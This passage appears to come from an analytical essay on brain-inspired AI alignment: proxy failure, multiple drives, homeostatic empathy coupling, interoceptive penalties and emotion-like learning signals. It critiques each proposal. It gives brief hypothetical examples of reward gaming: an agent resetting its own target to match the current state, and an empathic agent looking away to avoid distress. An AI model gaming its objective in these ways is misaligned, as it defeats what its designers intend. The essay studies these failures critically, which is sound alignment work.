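| 1 | 2 | 0 | 4 | −9 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 8 | −15 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 12 | −21 |

The reward from a dose triples in two days because the animal is getting worse. An animal that connected the overnight losses to the drug would stop taking it, but one that learned only from the immediate effects would want the drug more each day. The animal always has a target it could satisfy, but that target keeps moving. An artificial agent that could change its own target would instead have an incentive to move it closer to the current state. If a heating system is rewarded for keeping a room at 20 degrees and the room is at 16, it can earn full reward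 by resetting the target to 16.

John and colleagues call such cases proxy failure, which occurs when a system optimizes an approximation of what it is supposed to achieve. Their examples include the brain's decision-making, whose rewards are proxies for evolutionary fitness. Sweetness, for instance, was a good proxy for nutrition when sugar was scarce but is a poor one in a supermarket.

In *Dynamic diversity is the answer to proxy failure*, a commentary on that work, Kurth-Nelson, Sullivan and colleagues (2024) argue that the brain's main defense against proxy failure is to have many proxies. The hypothalamus has separate circuits for feeding, drinking and mating, other regions learn more flexible goals, and the striatum selects among them. Each goal is an imperfect proxy for fitness, but pursuing them all serves fitness better than pursuing any one to excess. On this view, addiction occurs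 when the system gets stuck on a single goal. Kurth-Nelson and colleagues extend the argument to AI and recommend a variety of systems with different objectives instead of concentrating intelligence in one place.

The commentary is short and argues mostly by analogy. Whether many goals protect an animal depends on how it combines them. Suppose it scores each option for food, company and safety. A meal with its group scores 5 on each, for a total of 15, while a drug falsely raises the food score to 100 and scores 0 on the others. An animal that adds the scores takes the drug. If no single score can exceed 10, the drug's total is 10 and the animal chooses the meal. The other goals protect the animal only because the food score has an upper limit, so in this example the two safety proposals do depend on each other.

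If the drug corrupted all three signals, it would score 30 and beat the meal again despite the limit. Multiple proxies protect well against errors that affect one proxy at a time, but much less against a fault in something they share, such as a common teaching signal or the mechanism that decides among them. People with addictions have as many innate drives as anyone else, so having many drives is not enough to prevent addiction.

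### Building in drives from the start

The brain's learning circuits and its innate rewards do different jobs. Vamplew and colleagues draw on Steven Byrnes's description of the brain, which separates errors about basic goals from other teaching signals. Kurth-Nelson and colleagues likewise distinguish hard-wired circuits for basic needs from the flexible goals that an animal learns in order to meet those needs. If this is right, the innate circuits matter for alignment because they determine what the learning is for. An engineer who copied only the brain's way of learning would still have to decide what to reward, and a drive for energy would not necessarily lead the machine to care about people.

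*Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024) studies adding such concern by coupling one agent's internal state to another's. Its agents learn by homeostatic reinforcement learning and have vulnerable bodies, meaning that the worse an agent's condition gets, the harder it is for the agent to look after itself. For example, suppose an agent lacks 1 unit of food, its partner lacks 4, and the agent's drive is the sum of both squared deficits. Giving away one unit changes the drive from 1² + 4² = 17 to 2² + 3² = 13, so sharing earns a reward of 4. Without the coupling it would earn −3. The agent still has a scalar reward. Such a design would need a safeguard, because an agent that shares its partner's distress only when it can see the partner could get relief by looking away.

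*Interoceptive machine framework* proposes a penalty for when a machine's internal variables leave a safe range. These variables could include energy, heat or strain on its motors. The review suggests that the penalty may stop success at the task from making up for serious internal damage, but subtracting it from the task's reward does not guarantee this. If the penalty for damage is 50 points and the reward for the task is 60, the machine still gains 10 points by damaging itself. To guarantee it, the penalty would have to grow without limit, or the task's reward would need a ceiling. The framework also sets out requirements that an experimenter could test, such as keeping the variables in range when something disturbs the machine.

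*Emotion-Inspired Learning Signals (EILS)* (Tiwari, 2025) applies set points to the learning process. Its agent tracks three signals, called stress, curiosity and confidence. When results are worse than expected, stress rises and the agent learns faster. In one test, the EILS agent learned to balance a pole on a cart, and after 500 episodes Tiwari roughly tripled gravity and doubled the pole's mass. The agent recovered in 45 episodes, while a standard PPO agent never recovered.

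The comparison was not very demanding, because the standard agent's learning rate had fallen almost to zero before the change. Tiwari averaged the results over only five runs and described a third task without reporting its results. After the agent recovered, stress settled at about 4 instead of returning to its starting level of 0. The experiments measured how quickly an agent adapts, but an agent could adapt quickly while pursuing a harmful goal.
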